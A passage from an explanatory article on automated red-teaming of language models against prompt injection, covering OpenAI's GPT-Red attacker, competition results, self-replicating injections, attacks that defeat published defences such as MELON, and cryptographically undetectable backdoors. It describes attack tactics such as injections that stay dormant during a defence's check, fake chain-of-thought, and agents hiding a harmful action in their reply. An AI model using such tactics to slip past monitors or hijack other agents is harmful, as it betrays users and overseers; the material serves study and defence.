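The grader recorded one success among the human attacks, but a person checked it and found a grading mistake. People wrote those attacks in 2025 and could not adjust them to GPT-5.6, so the test measures the model's resistance to old attacks.

The competition figures of 84% and under 4% are not directly comparable because they measure different things. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios. The figure of under 4% for GPT-5.6 is the average success rate over all attempts, which can be low even if an attacker who keeps trying succeeds in many of the scenarios. GPT-5.6 had the lowest average success rate of the models from GPT-5.3 onwards.

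Wallace and colleagues deliberately made the held-out sets hard. They ranked a collection of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and all the agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6's resistance to these attacks rose during training, so some of what it learned carried over to stronger attacks and new kinds of task. But it scored little more than 50% on the hardest sets. Some of the failures come from ambiguous cases and grading errors, which can keep any model from reaching 100%.

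In an August update to the model's system card, OpenAI gave more precise figures for indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the three models in the family. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded about one seventy-fifth as often as indirect ones. As TechRepublic notes, these rates apply to OpenAI's test scenarios and aren't the chance of a breach in real use. Real attackers usually can't practise as freely as GPT-Red, and deployed products have additional safeguards, which OpenAI left out of these tests. But a real attacker may also try something GPT-Red never would.

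It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 was trained to rank instructions but not against strong automated attackers, and GPT-5.6 also differs from it in general ability. The controlled runs are better evidence that a learning attacker helps, because the researchers changed only the attacker. However, those runs used a smaller defender and only direct injections.

A model can also resist attacks by refusing more requests or doing less. OpenAI reports that in its tests it found no loss of normal abilities and no sign that the gains came from refusing legitimate requests.

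### Attacks from the same family

Most of these tests used OpenAI's own attackers. Five of the six direct-injection benchmarks contain attacks from GPT-Red or related attackers, and the sixth uses attacks people wrote in an online game. One of the five consists of edge cases that exploit ambiguous instructions or scoring, so a model can improve on it partly by learning how OpenAI's checking programs apply the rules.

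GPT-Red is still a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, because in the replica of the competition it could use GPT-5.6's replies to revise its attacks. But its weights were trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6, like the attackers that beat the ninth Go defender, might find much more than GPT-Red did.

Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red also received less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns of conversation and on jailbreaks. OpenAI searched for jailbreaks separately. In its GPT-5.6 system card, it reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests. It also says it plans to keep running automated red-teaming while the model is in use.

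### GPT-6 Astra and attacks from outside OpenAI

OpenAI continued the method with its next flagship model, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. This cut the failure rate from 3.77% to 0.21%, or to about one-eighteenth. Resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%. OpenAI describes that test as saturated, meaning it can no longer measure whether a later model is better.

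Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, supplied a more independent check. Its benchmark contains 1,810 attacks selected from competitions in early 2026, covering coding, tool use and computer use. Averaged over the benchmark's harmful behaviours, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

Astra did better on both tests, with a threefold reduction on Gray Swan's and an eighteenfold reduction on the other. The tests count different things, so this gap doesn't prove that Astra learned to resist GPT-Red in particular. Still, 8.5% is a better guide than 0.21% to what a persistent outsider might achieve with known attacks. Astra had its safeguards enabled in Gray Swan's test, so training may not explain the entire gain. The test's attacks also predate Astra's release by months, and a new attacker working directly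 on Astra could do better.

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks partly with attackers it had not used in training. One of these held-out attackers wrote half the prompts in each fixed test, and Astra refused most of them. Others adapted over several turns of conversation and differed considerably from the training attackers. Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. These results are some of the better evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar attackers, although OpenAI built those attackers too.

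### Injections that copy themselves

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a kind of prompt injection that spreads from one agent to another, and compared it to a computer worm. The planted text instructs an agent to copy that text into the emails or files it writes. Another agent that reads them may then do the same.

Cross's *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (2026) credits GPT-Red with discovering these injections and says that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. 凤凰网's *从沙箱逃逸到AI“蠕虫”，OpenAI上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same disclosure, adds that the researchers observed the behaviour with weaker models in a controlled setting. Neither report describes such an attack on real users.

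If GPT-Red did find these injections, it can discover a class of attack that its designers had not listed. The injections also show a limit of the training game. The threat model has one defender and one planted text, and the attacker wins if that defender carries out the harmful goal. An agent that answers its email correctly but also copies the planted text into its reply may do no immediate harm, yet it exposes every agent that reads the reply to the injection. A test that scores only the first agent's task could miss this. According to Cross, OpenAI plans to train future models not to copy such text.

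### The flywheel claim

Wallace and colleagues call their method a flywheel for safety. They expect each more robust model to provide better training for the next attacker, which will then help make the next model more robust. OpenAI makes the same claim in its announcement.

OpenAI's controlled runs support the claim over a short period. Training against a learning attacker produced a better defender than training against a fixed one, and the attacker became more general when the defender was also learning. Attack success has also fallen with each model generation, which fits the claim. But OpenAI improved its models in many other ways between releases, and an attacker built from a more capable model might be stronger even without more robust defenders.

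The flywheel could also slow down if the defender gets too good. At a success rate of 0.05%, the attacker wins once in 2,000 attempts on average, so the two sides risk the disengagement that O'Reilly and colleagues describe. Practice queries help because the attacker can learn from a near miss within a single attempt. A new attacker trained directly against the latest model would also probably win more often than the old one. Including older models among the defenders gives the attacker opponents it can beat, as the weak versions of KataGo did for Wang and colleagues' Go attacker.

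## Which attacks does a loop fail to find?

When a trained attacker such as GPT-Red stops finding new attacks, there may be none left, or the loop may be unable to find the ones that remain. A loop can miss an attack for four main reasons:

- The threat model excludes the attack, so the attacker never tries it.
- The threat model allows the attack, but the search is too weak to reach it or would need extraordinary luck.
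- The attack does harm, but the judge doesn't reward it, so the attacker doesn't learn to repeat it.
- The attacker and the defender come from the same model or data, and neither produces attacks of that kind.

More computation can help a weak search, but it will never lead to a move that the threat model forbids.

### Moves that the threat model excludes

A threat model can exclude an attacker's knowledge of the defence as well as particular moves. MELON, a defence against indirect prompt injection, runs an agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tools' output. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, MELON flags the output as containing planted instructions.

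In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON with an automated search. The search succeeded in 76% of test cases without information about how MELON worked. When given the design, it produced injections that stayed inactive during MELON's second run, and its success rate rose to 95%. A loop whose attacker had no access to the design would therefore have underestimated this weakness.

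The threat model also determines where an attack may appear and how many steps it may take. Allowing more places or more steps makes the search harder. For example, an attacker that can choose among $N$ messages has $N^5$ sequences to search if it may send five in a row. Designers therefore have a practical reason to keep the threat model narrow, but the loop will then never test the excluded attacks.

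### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

MELON was one of 12 published defences in the study. The designers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests with fixed lists of attacks or with general-purpose attack programs on small budgets. Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack and chose the ones that seemed best suited to each defence:

1. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change.
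2. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks. The attacker gets five tries per session, sees the target's reply and a score after each, and has 32 sessions per test case.
3. Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite earlier attacks, keeps the promising results, and repeats this for up to 800 queries.
4. More than 500 people attacked the defences in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

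The table gives success rates for the automated attacks.

| Type of defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting 99%, RPO 98%, Prompt Sandwiching 95% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Separate filter | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel bypassed in every trial |

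These rates come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The attacks were also less successful against GPT-5 Mini, the most robust model in the automated tests. The benchmark's fixed attack never succeeded against it, but the evolutionary search succeeded 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the defence.

The three defences trained on attacks are the most relevant to loops. MetaSecAlign had let through only 2% of the benchmark's fixed attacks, but the search had a 96% success rate against it. The attackers usually beat these defences by making planted text look like instructions from the system's operator. But the three defences had mostly trained against fixed or weak attacks, so their failure doesn't directly show that loops with strong, learning attackers would fail too. Nasr and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that for image classifiers,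 only training that keeps optimising new attacks has produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack it used.

Data Sentinel comes closer to a counterexample, because its designers trained it with a min-max objective. It asks a language model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and flags an attack if the model fails to repeat the word. The reinforcement-learning attacker made little progress at first, then found a few partly successful attacks and quickly refined them. Its final attacks let the model repeat the secret word but redefined the main task, so a model asked whether a text was positive or negative classified it as spam or not spam instead. This is only one detector, but it shows that training against an optimised attacker isn't enough if that attacker misses a whole kind of attack.

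In the contest, people and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% and missed attacks that existed in the other nine. The search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so a designer watching its progress could have concluded that nothing was left to find. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the search did better than the other two people who attempted all 29.

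### Triggers too rare to find by chance

Suppose a language model misbehaves only when its input contains three particular tokens in a row. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible sequences. An attacker that tried a billion of them at random would have about one chance in 125,000 of hitting the right one. Longer inputs help, because a text of 1,000 tokens contains 998 sequences of three. But a billion random texts of that length would still have only about a 0.8% chance of including the trigger.

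If the score rose each time the attacker got a token right, the attacker could find the tokens one by one in at most 150,000 attempts. A reward that appears only on complete success gives no such direction. In reinforcement learning, a simple rule for changing the attacker's weights $\phi$ after $n$ attempts is to move them along

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a_i).$$

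Here $\pi_\phi(a_i)$ is the probability that the attacker makes attempt $a_i$, $R_i$ is the reward for that attempt, and $\bar R$ is the average reward. If every attempt fails, all the rewards and their average are zero, so the update is zero and the attacker gets no better at finding the trigger, even after a billion failures.

Nasr and colleagues likewise note that evolutionary search becomes random guessing when the score is only yes or no. To avoid this, they gave their attacker the target's replies and had another model grade each attempt from 1 to 10. Grading helps when a near miss gets a different reply from an attempt that is far off. In the three-token example, two correct tokens produce the same ordinary reply as none, so the grader can't tell the two attempts apart.

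Attackers based on language models mostly write readable text, so they are more likely than an attacker choosing tokens at random to find a trigger that is an ordinary phrase, and less likely to find one that is a meaningless string. Someone who wants a trigger to stay hidden can therefore use a meaningless string.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model during training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

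In one example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can secretly train it so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, gets the loan approved. It could then sell these changes to applicants.

One method uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The company builds a signature check into the classifier so that its decision changes when the low-order digits of an application are a valid signature for the rest. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This method works for any classifier, but it is only guaranteed to fool testers who query the classifier without looking inside. Further training by gradient descent doesn't necessarily remove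 the backdoor.

The other method hides the backdoor even from testers who can see every weight and all the training data. The company runs the standard training algorithm on the right data but replaces the algorithm's random numbers with specially chosen ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this result for two simple kinds of model. For models built on random Fourier features, detecting the backdoor would require solving problems about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers believe are hard. For neural networks with one hidden layer, detecting it would be as hard as finding a small, fully connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, and the two proofs don't cover large language models.

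A loop with a realistic budget can't get around these results. If someone invented a perfectly robust training method and a backdoor of this kind existed for it, a dishonest trainer could supply a classifier that looked just as robust but had a successful attack close to every input. The proofs assume a dishonest trainer and don't show that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident.

An outsider who can only poison the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, so training on those labels is a way to learn the rule. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and reconstruct the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way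 either.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. The attack and the reconstruction improved together when the secret key was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when it was much harder. The defender also needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. If the trigger is rare, the loop will get stuck searching for the first example, and Kaneko's theorem doesn't help with that search.

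### A public competition against 13 models

In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition in indirect prompt injection, probably the one that OpenAI later recreated to test GPT-Red. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

The organisers built 41 scenarios: 18 in which an agent used tools such as email, 15 in which it wrote code, and 8 in which it operated a computer through its screen. Participants controlled one piece of outside material, such as a message or a web page. They could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for, but they didn't know which model they were attacking. In most scenarios, they succeeded only if the agent carried out the action and then gave a reply that concealed it. Software checked the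 action, and a language model graded the reply.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer. These rates are weak evidence about today's models, but three other results bear on what a loop may miss.

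Attacks on Gemini succeeded 8.9% of the time when it used tools and 16.2% when it operated a computer. A loop that trained it only on planted text in tool responses would have missed computer use, its weakest area. The most successful strategies also differed between the two settings, with only one in the top three for both.

Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. They may not have kept finding new kinds of attack, though, since a participant could reuse a good template in another scenario. Dziemian and colleagues link some of the sharper rises to such templates.

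They also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attacker that trains mostly against weak defenders, such as older models, may therefore learn attacks that strong defenders resist.

Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely know as much about the agent's task as the participants did. The organisers also asked companies to switch off their extra filters. But participants had to conceal their attacks, which lowers the rates, and more skilled attackers might have done better, so the true limit could be higher.

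### Harm that earns no reward

The concealment requirement shows how a scoring rule can hide successful attacks. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also met the conditions for the reply. For Opus, 24% of the attempts that produced the harmful action met those conditions. An attacker who wants to delete files or move money may not care if the user finds out a minute later. A loop with this scoring rule would count most of Opus's harmful actions as failed attacks and train the attacker to avoid them.

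A loop can also miss a successful attack if the judge marks it as a failure. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, the software sometimes graded attacks wrongly, and the organisers had people settle appeals. In an automated loop, the attacker can't appeal, so it may abandon an attack that worked.

A loop can also miss attacks because of the opposite mistake, which is rewarding the attacker for something useless. The attacker that trained against StruQ got high scores by repeating a target phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. We learn little about the defence from those scores. If such tricks score higher than real attacks, training won't push the attacker to look further. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure they didn't depend on flaws in the scoring.

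### Blind spots that both sides share

An attacker built from the same model as the defender may tend to write the same kinds of text. If the model rarely writes a certain kind of text, the attacker will rarely try it, and the defender will get little training against it. Self-play in Go left attacks on rings of stones almost unexplored for a similar reason.

It is less clear how much this matters for language models. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacks for the evolutionary search. It succeeded in every test case against an undefended copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro but in only 75% against GPT-5 Mini, so attacking the same model was no obvious handicap. However, GPT-5 Mini may be harder to attack, and breaking each case once doesn't show that Gemini could find every kind of attack on itself. A better test would train attackers from several model families against one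 defender, then look for kinds of attack that only attackers from other families found.

People don't all try the same attacks either. One participant in Gray Swan's competition submitted a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Some of the other 463 participants used the same idea in different words. Dziemian and colleagues grouped attacks by similar wording, so it isn't surprising that a whole group came from one person.

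Loops and people can also find the same attack. OpenAI's trained attackers discovered fake chain-of-thought attacks, which were the most successful of the 27 strategies in the competition. They worked 4.3% of the time, only slightly more often than several others.

### Which missed attacks matter most?

A designer can't close every gap, so it helps to estimate the harm each one is likely to cause. Suppose attackers try a simple attack 10,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs 100. The expected loss is 10,000 a year. If they also try a sophisticated attack once every 20 years, with a 50% chance of success and a cost of 1 million if it succeeds, the expected loss from that attack is 25,000 a year. The rare attack matters more in this example, but its likelihood is much harder to estimate.

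In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that researchers have paid too much attention to sophisticated attacks. The team, which included people from Meta and Norton as well as universities, supports this with three case studies from industry. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the team could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients to fool a model.

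*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see the gradients of a deployed network intrusion detector and usually can't query it. They can more easily make simple changes to their traffic, which they can do without knowing anything about the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had described as real-world cases. In some, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved a real attacker's goal.

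The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody uses such methods, because successful attackers have little reason to publish their methods. Attackers also don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could make random changes and keep the ones that work best.

The argument about gradients also has little bearing on prompt injection, which people can carry out by writing ordinary text. It does support covering simple, low-effort attacks first, but the likelihood of an attack depends on the defence. Once a designer blocks the easiest attack, attackers have more reason to try the next easiest, just as the attacker in the two-component game moves to whichever component is open.

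### Ways to widen the search

One remedy is a novelty bonus, which gives the attacker extra reward for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. Suppose a familiar attack succeeds 60% of the time, a new kind succeeds 20% of the time, and each success is worth 1. Without a bonus, the attacker will keep using the familiar attack. A bonus of 0.5 raises the new kind's average reward to 0.7, so the attacker switches. But new nonsense also earns the bonus. If the bonus is above 0.6, nonsense earns a higher reward than the familiar attack, and the attacker can keep producing new nonsense forever. The designer can avoid this by giving the bonus only for successful attacks, but the bonus must then be greater than 2 to make the new kind more attractive than the familiar one.

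The designer also has to define novelty. A program can easily detect new wording, but two differently worded attacks may exploit the same weakness. Novelty rewards help least with exact triggers, because an attacker that never repeats itself still has 1.25 × 10¹⁴ sequences to try.

Quality-diversity search keeps the best attack of each type instead of only the best overall. Nasr and colleagues used MAP-Elites, a version that sorts attacks into a grid and keeps the strongest in each cell. In a few settings it worked better than a simpler evolutionary search, but they doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much. Their grid sorted attacks by length and by how much they differed from one another, which gives little information about how an attack works. Sorting by strategy might help more, as sorting programs by behaviour did in Core War. But the designer has to choose the categories in advance,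 and the search may discard an attack of an unforeseen type if a stronger one falls in the same cell.

People can supply attacks that a model wouldn't generate. Gray Swan runs an attack competition, gives each company the attacks on its own models, and shares the full collection with government institutes in Britain and the United States. It has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week public bug bounty for injections against production agents. These events have fewer independent attackers than the number of participants suggests. In the 2025 competition, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity.

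A defender that trains on these attacks as a fixed list may learn only those examples, as StruQ and MetaSecAlign seem to have done. Giving the attacks to a learning attacker as starting points is probably better, because the defender then also faces variations that nobody submitted.

Incident reports can reveal attacks the threat model excluded and targets nobody had thought to protect. But they come after the harm and cover only attacks someone noticed. A user who sees only an agent's final reply has no reason to report an injection the reply conceals. The agent's log might still show it, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. If a report includes the log, the designer can use it to rebuild the incident as a new scenario for the loop.

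## How can a designer tell whether the loop has finished?

Suppose an attacker succeeds in 60% of its attempts early in a loop and in 10% near the end. The defender may have become harder to attack, or the attacker may have forgotten tactics that used to work or got stuck refining one that no longer does. The success rate depends on both sides, so the designer can't tell from the fall alone which of them changed.

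A Google DeepMind experiment shows that a low attack success rate can be misleading. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injections in 100 scenarios. In each, the attacker plants text in a tool's output to try to make an agent call an unrelated tool with the right arguments. Sixteen copies of a language model draft injections, test them on the target and share notes. Copies of any of three Gemini Flash models failed to break Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 queries, but copies of Argon itself broke it in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within 320.

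A designer with only the Flash models would have seen a success rate of zero. The planted requests were harmless and Google's extra filters were off, so these figures measure how often the model obeys an outsider, not how much damage a real attack would do.

### Cross-play between saved stages

The test that takes the least work is to save copies of both sides after each round and play every saved attacker against every saved defender. This table uses invented figures to show how such cross-play can distinguish between the two explanations.

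| Pairing | If the defender improved | If the attacker got worse |
|---|---|---|
| First attacker, first defender | 60% | 60% |
| Last attacker, last defender | 10% | 10% |
| Last attacker, first defender | 80% | 10% |
| First attacker, last defender | 2% | 60% |

While the loop runs, the designer sees only pairings like those in the first two rows, which are the same in both cases. The designer needs the other two rows to distinguish the cases.

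Cross-play can reveal forgetting and cycling, but not a weakness that no attacker in the run found. An attacker that keeps its old skills but has stopped finding new ones produces the same pattern as an improving defender. Some of the Go defenders looked strong for this reason.

Saving the attackers is better than saving only the attacks they wrote. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) replayed the messages from 62 successful attacks three times against each of three models. The messages worked in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten and in 12% of trials on the other two. An old attack that fails against a new defender might therefore also have failed on a second try against the old one.

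### Attackers trained after the defender is frozen

A stronger test is to freeze the final system and train a new attacker against it. The new attacker hasn't trained against the earlier defenders, so it doesn't have the habits that the loop's own attackers learned from them. The ninth Go defender failed this test.

If the new attacker fails, the designer needs to know whether it could have succeeded against any system. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes an attacker built by reinforcement learning for each target model, and reports its success against an undefended version and two defended ones. The undefended version is a useful control, because an attacker that beats it but not the defended ones has at least learned to attack.

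New training doesn't guarantee new kinds of attack, though. Each time that attacker writes, it is given four examples from a pool of 16 human-written patterns. A designer should therefore train several attackers from different starting points and keep training them for a while after progress stops, since the original Go attacker succeeded only after a long stall.

### Attackers of a different design

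An attacker that searches differently from the one used in training may find attacks that the first one missed. For image classifiers, attacks that don't use gradients can expose defences that merely obstruct gradients.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, give a simple argument for testing many kinds of attack. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which a system survives the best attacker restricted to class $c$. If a designer tests only the classes in a set $S$, out of all classes $C$, then

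$$\min_{c\in S}R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c\in C}R_c .$$

The worst result among the tested attack classes overstates robustness unless the tests include the class the system handles worst. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case where the overstatement was large. Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. It survived in only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique, in which planted text imitates a new turn of the conversation. The general attacker was also allowed to use that technique but didn't use it fully.

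Damianakis and Psounis's own program tries 132 ways of constructing an injection and then reworks the ones that fail. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, it found successful attacks using more than 90% of the 34 techniques in its catalogue, while no rival attacker exceeded 65%. A high success rate doesn't imply this kind of coverage. In another system's tests, which they cite, a search that only refined promising attacks succeeded more often than one that only explored (45.5% versus 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 versus 81).

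Coverage still depends on the catalogue. *AutoPI* leaves out unreadable strings produced by optimisation, and it doesn't choose where to plant the text.

### Expert people

Skilled people can question the threat model, which a trained attacker normally can't, and they can notice harm that the judge doesn't count. Jain and colleagues point out that people can also pursue strategies that language models refuse to try.

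Human attackers don't always find more than automated ones, however. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from Gray Swan's human competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They describe human red-teaming as close to saturation, yet their own automated attacker broke Argon in a third of scenarios. The competition figure comes from old attacks reused on new models, so it doesn't show what an expert could do with several weeks and the finished system. A team of experts is also expensive, and nobody can repeat its search exactly on the next version.

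### Lower bounds, and what a proof adds

As in the poker experiments, any attacker that a designer actually trains gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If the trained attacker is $\hat a$, the worst allowed attack does at least as much damage as $\hat a$, so

$$\text{exploitability}(d)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(d,\hat a)\big]-v^* .$$

Training more attackers can raise this bound, but the true value stays the same even if they all fail. The measured loss also depends partly on luck, so a designer who trains 20 attackers and reports the best score will tend to pick a lucky attacker, and should rerun that attacker on new scenarios. For language models nobody knows the value of the game, $v^*$, so designers normally report the loss or the success rate itself.

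An upper bound requires a proof that covers every attack in a stated class. Suppose a linear spam filter blocks a message $x$ when its score, $w\cdot x+b$, is above zero. If the spammer can shift each feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the lowest score it can reach is

$$w\cdot x+b-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i| .$$

Suppose a message has a score of 5 and the absolute values of the weights add up to 40. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the lowest score is 1, so no allowed change gets the message through. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the lowest score is −3, so an attack exists.

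For a large neural network, finding the exact minimum usually takes too much computation. A prover instead computes a number that must lie below the minimum. If that number is positive, the message is safe from every allowed change. If it is negative, the designer still doesn't know whether an attack exists.

A proof covers only the attacks in its stated class, and the spammer might use one outside it, such as putting the message in a picture. For a language model, the designer would also need to define a harmful reply precisely, which is much harder than defining a wrong label.

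### No successes in 1,000 attempts

Suppose one attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts on randomly chosen scenarios and never succeeds. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{1000}$. To find the largest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx0.003 .$$

If all $n$ of an attacker's attempts fail, its success rate is below roughly $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 failed attempts, that limit is about 0.3%. A designer who wants to establish a rate below 0.01% needs about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures.

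This doesn't show how well a different attacker would do. In the DeepMind tests, each Flash attacker failed in all 100 scenarios, which puts its success rate below about 3%. Argon, with the same 150 queries per scenario, succeeded in 13%.

The limit also depends on what the designer counts as an independent attempt. Those 100 scenarios involved up to 15,000 queries per attacker, and counting each query separately would give a limit of 0.02%. That would be too low, because queries in the same scenario share a task, tools and goal, so they provide much less information than 15,000 independent tests would.

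### From one attempt to a hundred

A low rate per attempt can still mean that a persistent attacker nearly always gets in. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 3.8%, close to the average that OpenAI reported for GPT-Red's indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

$$1-(1-0.038)^{100}\approx0.98 .$$

The chance passes one half at the eighteenth attempt.

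The attempts may not be independent, because the 3.8% could be an average over very different scenarios. In the extreme case, the attack always works in 3.8% of the scenarios and never works in the others, so an attacker with 100 tries at one randomly chosen scenario would succeed only 3.8% of the time. If half the scenarios were safe and each try had a 7.6% chance of working in the other half, the attacker would succeed about 50% of the time. Fixed differences between scenarios always lower the attacker's chance of success below 98%.

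Learning can have the opposite effect. Argon broke 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. If every query had the same small chance of success, the expected figure at 320 queries would be about 26%, and differences between scenarios would make it lower still. The attacking agents therefore probably improved as they learned from their failures, although 100 scenarios is a small sample.

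A real defender can respond too, for example by blocking an account after several suspicious attempts.

### One round against fifteen

The *Adaptive Adversaries* benchmark, presented at the 2026 ICML conference, measures how much an attacker's persistence matters. Jain and colleagues ran 945 battles of up to 15 rounds each across 21 scenarios, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders. The attacker remembers its earlier attempts and the replies, but the defender starts each round in a new session, so the rounds resemble repeated visits by one outsider rather than a single long conversation.

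This table gives the share of battles that the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing. The rates were still rising at round 15, so the attackers hadn't found everything they could by then either. Jain and colleagues give slightly higher 15-round rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%, in the abstract on the conference site.

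Most of the benefit seems to come from learning. In a smaller experiment, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers that couldn't see them won none of 36, although both had 15 tries. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired.

Giving the defender a memory had the opposite effect in another set of battles, cutting attack success from 57% to 31%. A result for separate sessions therefore doesn't apply to one continuous conversation.

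The benchmark also shows that zero recorded successes can be weak evidence that a system is secure. In one scenario, the Opus attacker won none of five battles against Gemini, then won 10 of 15 in a follow-up. Five failures rule out only success rates above about 45%, and the models or their settings may have changed between the runs. In another scenario, the main scoring rule counted no successes in 45 battles, but a broader check found forbidden text in 24. Some of those replies only repeated text the attacker had supplied, so the broader count may be too high.

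Averages can also hide a weakness to a particular attack. In a larger follow-up, attackers got Opus to reveal another user's secret in 30 of 60 battles but never got it to accept a forged review score. Gemini revealed the secret in three of 60 battles and accepted the forged score in 26.

### What a successful attack costs

If a determined attacker can usually find an attack that works, how hard it is to find may be a better measure of robustness than whether it exists. Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness as the amount of computation needed to train an attacker that beats the system.

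In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how the compute needed for a successful attack changes as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. They mostly studied language models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attack examples, successful or not, to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds.

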